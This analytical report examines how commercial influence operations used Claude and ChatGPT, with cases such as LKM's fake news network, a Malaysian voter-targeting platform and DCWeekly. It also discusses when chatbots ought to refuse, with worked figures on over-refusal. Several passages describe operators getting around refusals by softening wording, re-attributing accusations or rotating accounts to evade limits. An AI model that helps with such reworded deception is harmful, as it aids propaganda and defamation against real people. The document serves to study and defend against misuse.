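The Hacker News lists at least four campaigns with little in common. Some accounts presented the United Arab Emirates as a better place for business than Europe, citing Europe's regulations. Others discussed energy security with Europeans or cultural identity with Iranians. Still others supported Albanian figures, attacked opposition politicians in an unnamed European country, or promoted development projects and politicians in Kenya. The posts were usually moderate in tone, and the operator aimed to keep the accounts running for a long time rather than to go viral.

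Anthropic concluded from this variety that the operator was selling a service. That is reasonable, since one government is unlikely to want all of these messages. The clients are unidentified, but all were outside the United States. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm a connection with any state.

The best-known figure from the case is that the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of authentic users. This counts the people the network approached, including anyone who never noticed that a fake account had liked their photo. Anthropic does not say how many of these people replied.

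### Seventy newspapers from one agency

In September 2026 Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites, all supplied through a single Claude account, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Anthropic labels the case GTG-54002. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake X accounts commented on the material. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

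The operators registered the web addresses from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. The sites looked like independent local newspapers, but they all ran on the same hosting set-up. This saved the operators work and later allowed Anthropic to connect the sites with one another.

Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real journalists. The operators always asked for the same format, including an exact number of characters, web formatting and three or four links to other articles on the site, so software could publish the articles without an editor. The format was also meant to raise the sites in search rankings, a normal service for an advertising agency. The operators signed the articles with the names of invented reporters so each site seemed to have its own staff.

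The operators had Claude rewrite a single source article in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. They also added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated parts of the world without the context needed to make sense of them. Each site looked like a newspaper with a consistent outlook, so only a reader who compared several would notice that the same operation was publishing opposing views.

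Anthropic interprets this as the behaviour of a firm that changed its position according to who was paying. That may well be right, but Anthropic inferred the payment from the content and could not confirm who any of the customers were. Advertising could also explain at least part of the network. Websites that rank well in searches can earn money from advertisements, so a publisher who only wants visitors might also give each audience the politics it prefers. The fake commenters would also help attract visitors.

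The sites' articles on Congo are the best evidence of a political client. There were 318 of them, and they generally supported the country's government on mineral deals and its conflict with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes, each with its tone adapted to the site's region, while many X accounts shared the links. This looks like a planned campaign, which a publisher interested only in search traffic would have less reason to organise.

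Even so, 318 articles are less than 4 per cent of the total. Anthropic calls the focus on Congo heavy, partly because the network's Congo news page became its most shared account on X in the first few weeks. But most of the fake personas that followed the network's accounts then were also tied to Congo. The page's popularity is therefore much better evidence of where the operators put their effort than of what Congolese readers wanted.

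Anthropic suspects that the work served at least one client with a stake in the conflict, but found no sign that a government directed it. Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026) presents Anthropic's suspicion as fact, describing LKM as serving clients with strong interests in the conflict.

The article is more valuable for its interviews in Kinshasa. Hobab Watukalusu, a fact-checker at Soma Média Lab, told Global Voices that his team had not recognised the operation's full extent before Anthropic published its findings. He and his colleagues work with unreliable electricity and expensive internet. Another journalist, Joël Kaseso, said that most tools for analysing such campaigns cost money. A client trying to influence this conflict would have faced few people with the time to compare 70 websites.

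Anthropic also says that it stopped the operation early, before it could build a real audience. Calling this early is generous, because the sites probably had at least two and a half months to find readers. They were already publishing together in September 2025. According to CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026), Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

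### A control panel for Malaysian politics

The last of the five firms sold access to a platform as well as content. In a case it calls GTG-84005, Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The operators' documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

Whatever effect it had on Claude, the platform's disguise as a defence against disinformation could have been useful with customers, because a public body can openly buy software that detects fake accounts but could hardly publish a tender for software that runs them. Both kinds of software also have to follow what people say online and sort accounts into groups, so they need some of the same parts.

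The operators had loaded millions of voter records into the voter-profiling system, which directed messages at disputes over race, religion and royalty. These are among the most sensitive subjects in Malaysia, a monarchy with a Malay Muslim majority and large Chinese and Indian minorities.

The platform spread the messages through its fake accounts on X and a fake news site called "Malaysia Pulse", whose web address the operators registered on 10 May 2026. The site collected real Malaysian news reports, had Claude rewrite them several times, and published them under invented bylines. It also reprinted articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, and removed any mention of the source. The operators may have used these articles only to fill the site, since state news agencies publish a lot of free text, so the reprints do not show that Russia or China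 was a client.

The operators also produced what looked like intelligence files on an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Anthropic says the allegations in them were entirely made up. Claude found nothing to support the claims when it researched them, and it refused some of the requests.

The material favoured the government of Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim. Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account, in addition to the files on an opposition politician. CNA notes that Anthropic did not say who made the request or who paid for the Malaysian work, and that it established no connection with Anwar or his office. Anthropic also did not link the platform to a particular election. Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* gives February 2028 as the latest date for the next general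 election.

The Malaysian work may not have had a paying client yet. Anthropic found that the operators had pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but found no evidence that they got it. A firm in that position might build a demonstration at its own expense and choose examples that would please the government. This would explain why the activity favoured Anwar even if no one near him ordered it. The published evidence fits a secret client just as well.

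The regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, has denied carrying out or taking part in the operation and said that such activity lay outside its role, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic爆黑客滥用AI操纵马国选民影响选举*. UMNO, a party in the governing coalition, called on the authorities to find out who controlled and funded the operation.

The Malaysian investigation has made little progress. CNA's *Malaysia wants Anthropic to explain AI use in influence campaign* (2026) reports that the communications ministry told parliament in a written answer on 17 November 2026 that the regulator was seeking more information from Anthropic. About a week later, the deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that Anthropic had not responded and that the investigation had no new information. Malaysiakini's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*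 reports that an opposition member then asked about the million artificial views. Teo said this was separate from the allegations in Anthropic's report, although the request for the views appears in that report.

In 2025 Malaysiakini uncovered at least 263 accounts boosting support for Anwar on Facebook, and found links between them and an official in the youth wing of his party. No published evidence connects this network of fake supporters with the Istanbul company's platform.

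The firm's initials have caused some confusion in Turkey, where a different company, Bilgi Birikim Sistemleri, also uses the name BBS. That company told the technology site DonanımHaber that it had nothing to do with the domains or organisations in Anthropic's report (*Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması*, 2026).

### Why the sellers' figures prove little

A firm that sells influence has a reason to exaggerate its results, and its clients can't easily check them. A client who hired an auditor or complained publicly, as an ordinary advertiser could, would reveal that they had paid for fake personas. The client may therefore have to rely on the firm's own numbers.

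The Malaysian platform's dashboards counted the likes and views that its fake accounts produced for each target. They showed figures in the millions for one senior government official's account. Anthropic could not verify these figures because they came from the operators' own tools. Even accurate figures would be poor evidence of influence, because the dashboard let operators set how many artificial views a target should receive, and the platform could reach that number without any Malaysian voter seeing the content.

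Buyers of fake engagement do not always get the amount they order. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that studies strategic communications, tested this by buying fake engagement on several platforms. After 72 hours, the average number of fake comments on Instagram advertisements was 340 per cent of what the researchers expected. The figure was about 25 per cent on X and about 21 per cent on YouTube, and no comments appeared on TikTok. A dashboard that records orders could therefore greatly overstate or understate the engagement delivered, depending on the platform.

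Sales claims can also be true but misleading. Comm&Sense said in its pitches that it had created five TikTok channels for the president's agenda, and OpenAI found all five. Each had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers, and at least one video had more than a million views. But other videos on the same channels had fewer than 100 views, and many of the comments came from the operation's own accounts, so OpenAI advised caution about all of the figures.

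The Facebook comments are easier to assess because they appeared under other people's posts. The operators hoped to flood the comment sections, but under one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN they posted several hundred of about 23,000 comments. Across both platforms, the comments OpenAI found each had fewer than ten likes, replies or shares, and most had none.

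## When should a chatbot refuse text that is harmless in itself?

A chatbot has good reason to refuse otherwise harmless text when the request shows that someone will use the text to deceive the public, or when the text could put a named person in danger. Most requests for covert political content give no sign of either, and a model that refused every comment in praise of a minister would turn away many more honest users than propagandists. AI companies therefore train their models to refuse some requests and deal with much of the rest by banning accounts.

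### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave, while its separate usage policies cover what people may do with them. A customer can therefore break the usage policies with text that the model was right to write.

In the Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to write content specifically designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. This is a "root" rule, which neither users nor outside developers can override. For example, a model should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It should also refuse to write a series of posts meant to stir up anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25 by dwelling on their money worries. But it should write a persuasive speech for an election candidate to give to a general audience.

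The rule depends only on whom the text addresses, so it doesn't deal with the separate problem of hidden authorship. Fifty comments praising a president could pass if they address no particular group, even if fake accounts will post them. A party's leaflet that plays on young voters' fears would fail, even with the party's name printed on it.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate he is thinking of voting for. OpenAI wants the model to give him only relevant information and general arguments, even though persuasion tailored to him might seem harmless because he asked for it. Otherwise, it explains, anyone could get tailored persuasion by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The model doesn't have to work out whether the man is telling the truth, and if he is, he still gets a useful answer.

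OpenAI is much more permissive about opinion and fiction. It wants its models to argue for almost any position on request, from a three-storey building limit to the merits of Stalin's leadership, and to join in role-play without insisting on balance. A novelist could presumably request a manipulative speech for a fictional demagogue, because the speech isn't designed to change the politics of a real group. But an operator shouldn't be able to get text for a real campaign by calling it a story, because the only contextual exception to OpenAI's rule on targeted political content is for text that the user supplies.

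OpenAI tells its models to translate, summarise, paraphrase or correct text that the user has pasted in, even if the models should not have written that text themselves. They may not add harmful material of their own. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so changing its form adds little risk, and that many other tools can do the same job. This exception matters for influence operations because the people running them often ask chatbots to translate and edit text.

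This reasoning suits dangerous information better than propaganda. Someone who has a recipe for an illegal drug can follow it whether or not a chatbot corrects the spelling. But a Russian operator who has written a post for German voters can't reach most of them until it is in German, and the translation may be all that the operator wants from the model. OpenAI's point about other tools is stronger, since ordinary translation software could also translate the post, though perhaps less convincingly.

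The rules for customers are stricter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibit deceit, spam, impersonation, political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, prepare internal memos or draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to mass-produce posts and comments, decide which voters should receive which message, or feed messages into distribution software. OpenAI bans messages tailored to groups of voters even if a person checks them first. It also bans fake endorsements, fake letters from voters and other astroturfing.

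These restrictions apply to everyone, including campaigns that openly sign their work. OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. A ban on volume means the company doesn't have to decide whether a batch of posts is covert, but it also takes a useful tool away from honest campaigns. The ban leaves out posts that don't support or oppose a candidate, party or ballot measure, which can include posts against data centres or in favour of Russia. For those, OpenAI has to rely on its broader rules, such as the one against deceit, and a single request seldom shows whether the customer will break them.

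OpenAI's Model Spec explains that spam and scams are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they depend on how people use the text afterwards. OpenAI therefore deals with them mainly at what it calls the system level, which can include blocking requests and monitoring for unusual activity.

### Honesty towards the user and towards everyone else

A chatbot makes a sincere assertion when it answers a question in its own voice and the user takes the answer as its best account of the facts. A false answer would then deceive the user. But when a user asks for a comment by an invented person, the chatbot is writing in a role, and the user isn't deceived.

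OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its rule against lying. In one example, a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and the model supplies a false unemployment rate. OpenAI does not count this as a lie because the user can't reasonably expect the figure to be true. But someone who reads the same figure in a fake newspaper isn't told that it was made up.

Under the rule, OpenAI's models should not mislead third parties by default, but a user or developer can override this with an explicit instruction. In another example, a company has told its chatbot to hide from customers that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI wants the model to deflect when a customer asks. OpenAI adds that a developer who uses the model's output to mislead others may be breaking its usage policies. OpenAI thus treats the deception of third parties largely as a matter of the user's or developer's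 conduct.

It makes sense to distinguish a model's own lies from the deceptions it helps other people carry out. An interpreter who accurately translates a politician's lie has not lied, though she may still have been wrong to take the job. If a model treated every untrue sentence it wrote as its own lie, it could not write a novel or play a shopkeeper in a language lesson. A developer therefore needs a separate rule about harm to decide which deceptions the model should refuse to help with.

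### Three refusals and what followed

OpenAI and Anthropic describe three operations in which a model did refuse part of the work. All three carried on.

In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help plan the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The user already had a draft with six lines of attack and wanted help improving it, so they still had a plan after the refusal. According to OpenAI, the status report that the user brought back about two weeks later broadly followed the draft. It covered five of the six themes, leaving out only the positive comments about Inner Mongolia. It also claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support.

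The campaign seems to have done badly. OpenAI found that its posts on X and Pixiv typically got no response, and that its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. Many operations that had plenty of help from a chatbot did no better, so these results don't show that the refusal worked.

ChatGPT refused to help plan one Chinese influence operation, but the same user regularly had it edit reports on others, so the headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) overstates the refusal. OpenAI does not explain why the model treated the editing requests differently from the plan. They may have looked like ordinary office work, or the model may have treated them as corrections to existing text.

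In the Bangui case, the operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants. Anthropic says the aim was to draw the security forces' attention to them, so the text could have led to arrests or violence even if few people read it. Claude refused, and the operator continued with claims attributed to anonymous sources. Anthropic doesn't say whether those claims still identified anyone. If they did, the refusal changed little except the attribution, but otherwise it may have protected the people concerned.

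Claude refused several requests from the builders of the Malaysian election platform, some only partially. It identified one fabricated file as material for political defamation and objected to wording that openly evoked a psychological operation. According to Anthropic, the operators negotiated milder language and kept building towards the same capability. A writer can easily satisfy an objection to wording by removing the military terms and keeping the allegations. The defamation objection concerned the file's substance, but the operators still used Claude to revise their fabricated dossiers. Anthropic does not say which passages Claude refused to write and which it eventually wrote.

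The operators responded to refusals by doing the work without the model, attributing the claim differently or asking in milder terms, none of which required a clever story. A refusal was hardest to get around when the harmful detail was essential to the request. For example, an accusation that leaves out the person's name no longer does what the operator wanted.

These cases may understate how useful refusals are. An operator who gives up after the first refusal leaves little to investigate and is unlikely to appear in a threat report, so the published cases are mostly about people who persisted. The companies also don't say how many similar requests their models granted, so the three cases don't show how often the models refuse such requests.

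In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that compliance with the company's Model Spec rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This suggests that models are following OpenAI's rules more closely but still break them fairly often. Most of the Model Spec has nothing to do with political deception, though, so the figures can't show how often a model would help a propagandist, or whether presenting the request as fiction or marketing would change the result.

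### Why most refusals could be mistakes

If covert requests are rare, a rule that catches most of them can still be wrong in most of its refusals. In an invented example, a company receives 100,000 requests for batches of political posts, and 1,000 of them (1 per cent) come from covert operations. The other 99,000 are legitimate, meaning here that the people behind them will sign the posts honestly.

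Suppose the model refuses 90 per cent of the 1,000 covert requests and 5 per cent of the 99,000 legitimate ones. It correctly refuses 900 requests and wrongly refuses 4,950, so only about 15 per cent of its refusals are right. Although the model refuses a small share of legitimate requests, there are so many of them that most of its refusals are mistakes.

Changing one or two of the assumptions gives very different results:

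| Invented case | Covert requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 900 of 1,000 | 4,950 of 99,000 | 15% |
| More accurate rule, which wrongly refuses 0.5% of legitimate requests | 900 of 1,000 | 495 of 99,000 | 65% |
| Narrow rule, which refuses only requests that reveal the deception | 300 of 1,000 | 99 of 99,000 | 75% |
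| Original rule, but with 10% of requests covert | 9,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 90,000 | 67% |

Under the narrow rule, the chatbot fails to refuse 700 of the 1,000 covert requests, but it refuses very few honest users. This estimate assumes that 30 per cent of operators reveal what they are doing and that one honest user in a thousand writes something that looks equally suspicious. Nobody has published the real proportions. The operators in the threat reports were often candid, but investigators may find candid operators more easily.

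Whether the original rule is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The rule turns away 5.5 honest users for every covert request it refuses. That could be acceptable if a wrong refusal wastes a few minutes of someone's time and a correct one prevents serious harm. But if half of the refused operators reword their requests and succeed, the rule stops only 450 of them and wrongly refuses 11 honest users for each one it stops. Some operators would also find the text elsewhere, and much of what they published would have had almost no readers anyway.

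OpenAI's ban on mass-produced campaign messages avoids part of this calculation, because it bars even honest campaigns from generating the batch. Those campaigns still lose something, but the ban reflects a judgement that the loss is acceptable for now.

### Refuse more often, or act against the account?

The case for stricter refusal is strongest when operators state the deception in the request. The Kenyan marketer told Claude to make directed posts look like spontaneous public comment, and the Philippine firm told ChatGPT that it wanted to flood comment sections. An honest campaign has little reason to ask for either. Some researchers and novelists might, but a model could often help them with a single example or a description of how such campaigns work. Neither would be of much use to someone who needs fifty posts.

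Developers also have a weaker argument that the model lacks context when operators give it permanent instructions. The Emirati operator's "Deadshot" file, which stated the covert campaign's mission, accompanied hundreds of sessions. A model that receives the mission with each request has much better evidence of the request's purpose than one that receives only a text to translate, and it could at least refuse tasks that depend on a false identity.

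Another argument for refusal is that a ban may come too late. A company may ban an account only after months of work, and the ban does not remove articles already published or withdraw false accusations already sent to the police. An accusation against a named person may do harm even if few people see it. In the Bangui case, it made sense for the model to refuse at once, whatever investigators might later learn about the operator.

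Stricter refusal can only respond to what the operator chooses to reveal. Where a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI tells its models to assume the best and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Not asking is sensible, because dishonest users can lie and the question would annoy everyone else. If the user reveals an illicit purpose, however, the model should refuse even information it would have given to somebody else. Operators who state their purpose therefore face more refusals than those who don't. If models refused more often, operators would have a reason to stop stating their purpose, and many could do so without inventing a false one.

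If chatbots refused all such editing, the companies would lose evidence. The status report on the Takaichi campaign, for example, led OpenAI to the posts. If the model had refused from the start, the user might have taken the reports to another tool. An unpleasant consequence of tolerating such requests is that a company may learn about the harassment of dissidents partly by helping to document it. Editing a report after the event probably helps an operation less than improving its plan, so there is a stronger case for tolerating it, but only if somebody at the company notices what the user is doing.

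In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also objects on principle to training models to choose which instructions to obey according to their own view of what is good for society. Such a model could help the political causes it judged beneficial and refuse others. People with good reasons to hide their names would also risk being refused, because a dissident who writes under a pseudonym and asks for text that doesn't sound like him makes much the same request as a propagandist with a fake persona.

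For ordinary translations and untargeted political comments, it is therefore better to leave the decision to people who can examine the whole account. They can see whether a user asks for one letter to an editor or for fifty comments a day in the names of different people, and they can compare the output with posts online. They also make mistakes, and losing an account is worse for an honest user than being refused one answer. But they can wait for more evidence before they act, whereas the model has to reply immediately.

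Chatbots should continue, as a rule, to refuse requests for false accusations against real people and requests that openly depend on deceiving the public. Refusing these does little harm to honest users, and the three operations show that models can recognise at least some of them. Operators may still reword the request or switch to an open-weight model.

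## Does a chatbot let an operation produce more?

A chatbot probably lets an operation publish more articles. The best evidence comes from DCWeekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, whose operators more than doubled its daily output after they started using a language model. For nearly every other operation, nobody has published a comparison with what the same people produced without AI.

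Producing more can mean publishing more texts, working in more languages, running more personas, or doing the same work with fewer staff. An operation can make one of these gains without the others. A newsroom that translates the same ten articles into five languages may reach readers abroad, but it has no new stories and may have as many staff as before. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic gives a total number of texts for only two of its nine influence cases, though it counts languages or fake accounts in several others. It often says that AI did the work of a team, but it never counts an operation's staff before and after it began using AI.

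### DCWeekly before and after the switch

In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied DCWeekly because its operators changed their method partway through. The site had a ready-made publishing template and fictitious journalists. Most of its articles were probably there to make it look like a real newspaper, so that readers would believe the fabricated stories published among them. The site published more than a dozen of these stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, including one that claimed President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

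Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and from RT, changing little except the name of the original outlet. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often matched an article another outlet had published the same day. One of the first day's articles carried a note attributing it to OpenAI's GPT-3.

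Wack and colleagues collected a nearly complete record of the site before its public exposure in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 articles it published from April to November, about 94 a day. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. Output had fallen substantially in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have shown an even larger increase. A second test looked for a sudden jump in weekly posts at the switch and also found a significant increase. But tests of this kind usually give most weight to the weeks closest to the change, so the slump could have inflated the result.

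The model probably helped the site because its operators had been short of suitable articles to copy. Copying is quicker than rewriting, but it only worked with outlets that shared the site's slant, and there were few of those. With a model, the operators could take a neutral report from a mainstream outlet and add the slant, or translate a Russian one into English. They also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to choose which ones to use.

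Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time. The operators might have hired people or received more money. The study also doesn't show what the articles cost to produce. The researchers describe the result as an increase in disinformation, but they counted all articles, most of which were rewritten news. They don't report whether the operators invented more stories of their own.

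### A wider range of topics?

To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation. It finds words that tend to appear together, treats each group of words as a topic, and describes every article as a mixture of topics, of which there were 28 in this case. They then calculated the entropy of each mixture:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic has an entropy of 0, and the figure rises as an article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 afterwards. That is an increase of about 55 per cent, though the study describes it as almost double. If the logarithms are natural, the change is roughly equivalent to going from an article split 92 to 8 per cent between two topics to one split 83 to 17.

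This measure applies to each article separately, so a site that published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score 0. The figures therefore show that individual articles became more mixed, which could be a result of how the model rewrote them. The change in sources is better evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects.

The articles' subjects also shifted. The researchers used another language model to score how strongly each article supported statements such as "The text mentions guns", on a scale from 0 to 1. Between June and October 2023, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news. The score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. War between Israel and Hamas began in October, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers allowed for articles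 about Israel and Ukraine. Wack and colleagues accept that the shift may have been accidental. Fox News had become one of the site's main sources by then, so the operators may have picked up its mix of stories.

### Did the articles become less persuasive?

More articles would help a propagandist less if each one convinced fewer people. To test for this, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults using 20 DCWeekly articles about the war in Ukraine, ten chosen at random from each period. Each participant saw articles from only one period. After reading, participants rated the website's credibility and their agreement with the article's main claim, both on five-point scales.

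Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. Those from before the switch were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the website differed by about 0.05 points on the five-point scale, which was not significant either.

The survey borrowed its measure of persuasion from an earlier experiment. According to Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, researchers in that experiment showed 8,221 Americans either real propaganda articles from Russian or Iranian campaigns or versions the researchers had generated themselves. DCWeekly's AI articles are more realistic material because actual propagandists produced them.

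DCWeekly's earlier articles were copied from other outlets, so the survey compared the model with those outlets' writers, not with what DCWeekly's own staff could have written. It covered only one subject, on which many Americans already had an opinion. There could also be a difference too small to detect among 880 people. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the articles became much less persuasive when the operators used the model to produce more of them, at least among people who read them for a survey.

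### A hundred batches of fake news in Bangladesh

In the Bangladeshi operation that Anthropic calls GTG-54006, one person automated the work from the start. The operator, based in Gaibandha District in the north of the country, wrote a program that sent requests directly to Claude. Each run produced 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 picture descriptions, all for invented news in Bengali. Claude can't generate images, so the operator probably gave the descriptions to another company's model.

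The chatbot's text went into shared online folders, and the operator turned it into audio and video for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. A second program queued videos on YouTube at least a month ahead. The intended viewers were rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, and the operator asked for stories simple enough for people with limited literacy. The stories accused the party's rivals, the interim government and student protest leaders of being foreign agents or of wanting to govern like the Taliban. Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League directed or paid for the work.

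In total, the operator generated at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 picture descriptions. Each total is exactly 100 times the number per batch, so all three probably come from a single count of about 100 runs. Together the items add up to 3,300 pieces of content, which sounds like much more than 300 stories, but both figures describe the same runs.

Three hundred stories is not a huge number. DCWeekly published that many articles in just over three days, on average. A person who invented three stories a day, with no reporting to do, would finish in 100 days. The operator may have saved more work by not having to write every headline and picture description as well, or by leaving the programs to run with little supervision. Anthropic calls the operation sustained but doesn't say how long it lasted, so the 100 batches could have taken a few busy days or several months.

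The operator also rotated through 29 Claude accounts, partly to get around usage limits. If the operator spread the work evenly, each account produced only three or four batches. Usage limits and the risk of a ban may have restricted this operation more than writing time did.

### Comparing the volumes

Published figures for different operations are hard to compare because they measure different things. In the table, "no total" means the published account gives no overall number of texts.

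| Operation | Texts | Languages | Accounts or sites | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCWeekly | 22,889 articles, copied until 20 September | English | One site | April to November 2023 | Wack and colleagues |
| LKM's news network | At least 8,913 articles | About 20 | About 70 sites, each with an X account, and over 250 commenting accounts | Not given | Anthropic |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Bengali | Several channels, not counted | Not given | Anthropic |
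| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50, no total | Not given | Not given | Not given | Anthropic |
| Malaysian platform | No total | Not given | About 1,000 X accounts | Not given | Anthropic |
| Emirati campaign | No total | Not given | About 300 fake influencers | Not given | Anthropic |
| Three Iranian institutions | No total | Six in use, 20 planned | More than 100 channels, for one of the three | Not given | Anthropic |
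| Service exposed in early 2025 | No total | Not given | More than 100 personas | Not given | Anthropic |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | More than 50,000 posts | Not given | Thousands of accounts | Not given | The operators, in reports that OpenAI saw |

DCWeekly is the only operation in the table with both a total output and the period it covers, so it is the only one whose rate of output can be calculated. LKM, the French advertising agency, had about 127 articles for each of its 70 sites. At its average rate, DCWeekly would have taken about 95 days to publish as many articles as LKM's whole network. LKM's network seems more impressive for its spread across countries than for the number of articles it published.

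Its twenty languages are also the clearest gain in the table, since few advertising agencies employ writers in that many. But ordinary translation software is older than chatbots, and the number of languages doesn't measure the quality of the text in each. DCWeekly's operators published only in English, but translation by the model let them use Russian articles as sources.

Counts of personas are weaker evidence that a chatbot lets an operation produce more, because they can include accounts that were never used. In a surveillance case, Anthropic found more than 255 fake social media accounts that a commercial vendor had prepared, but it did not conclude that anyone had used them.

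A high volume of text is poor evidence that an operation used AI, because large operations existed before chatbots. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency at its height had a team of 400 people and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups. That is only two or three pieces per person each week, which is implausibly few for people paid to write online comments, so the team probably had other work as well. DCWeekly averaged about 650 articles a week, and for most of that time its operators were only copying existing articles.

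### Microsoft's count of AI content

Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) charts the number of "assessed AI content samples" that the company attributed to hostile states, by the date each sample appeared online, from January 2023 to July 2025. Zhou reported that the July 2025 figure, more than 200, was over four times the July 2024 figure, while the Associated Press (2025) said it was more than double. Both can be true, but they give readers very different ideas of the increase.

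None of these figures is an annual total. The chart's labels leave it unclear whether each point is a monthly count or a running total. The July 2025 figure also falls just outside the twelve months to June 2025 that the report covers, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025).

Microsoft evaluates AI content by what is at stake, how far the content spread and how long it lasted, but it does not say how its analysts found the 200 samples, which platforms they searched or whether a sample means one video or a whole campaign. The count clearly leaves out a lot, since LKM's network alone published over 40 times as many articles as there are samples in the count. However, Microsoft would have had no reason to include a commercial network that it had not linked to a state. AI video and cloned voices are also easier to recognise than AI text, so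 the count may be missing most AI-written comments and articles.

The chart shows only that Microsoft found much more AI content in 2025 than two years earlier. This could happen even if no operation published more than before, because operators might have replaced photographs and human newsreaders with generated ones. Microsoft (2026) lists ten main findings in its summary of the next edition, and none of them updates the count.

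### Fewer staff, and the missing comparison

Claims about staff are the most common and the least tested. Anthropic's comparisons with a trained editorial team and a staffed office are plausible, but they are estimates of the staff the work would have required. The closest thing to a before-and-after account comes from a Chinese surveillance case, in which a unit that collected intelligence on religious groups shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic doesn't give the number of analysts or the earlier output, so readers can't calculate how much more each person produced.

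Several of Anthropic's influence cases, including those in Kenya, Bangladesh and the Emirates, involve only one Claude user. More people may have worked on the operations without using Claude. The radio station in Bangui, for example, had its own writers.

DCWeekly published a few articles with the model's notes to the operators still attached, such as a reminder that the text favoured Republicans. Anyone who had read these articles before publication would probably have deleted the notes, so the operators seem to have used fewer editors as well as fewer writers.

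Cheaper production could also increase the number of operations without making any of them larger. In *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025), C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection company Alethea, said that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence operations as a service. He did not say how many.

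AI companies can't easily measure on their own whether a chatbot lets an operation produce more, because they see what an operator generates with their model but usually nothing from before the operator signed up. Outside researchers could sometimes find that earlier output. For instance, Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel is public, so a researcher who knew when its former editor-in-chief started using Claude could count the posts before and after that date. An increase wouldn't necessarily be due to Claude, because Moldova held an election in September 2025 and a propaganda channel would probably have published more that summer anyway.

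## Do real people see the material, and does it change their minds?

Most of the chatbot-written material that AI companies caught seems to have reached few real people, and the material that reached the most came from broadcasters that already had wide audiences. In experiments, reading AI-written propaganda or arguing with a chatbot shifts people's opinions, though much of the shift fades within months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not reported measuring the opinions of people reached by real operations.

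### Comparing the Breakout categories

Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report on the Breakout Scale, leaving out only the accounts that supplied Russian state media. OpenAI put the Burke Institute operation at the lower end of Category Three. None of the five cases in OpenAI's May 2024 report scored above a two. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Meta had recently reached a similar conclusion about inauthentic activity on its platforms.

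A Category Two operation can have a tiny audience. IUVM, an Iranian operation and one of the five cases, had lost web domains to the FBI and accounts to repeated takedowns. Its remaining accounts on TikTok and two Russian social networks had 10, 76 and 274 followers, according to The Atlas News' *Threat Intelligence Report Shows ChatGPT Use in Influence Operations* (2024).

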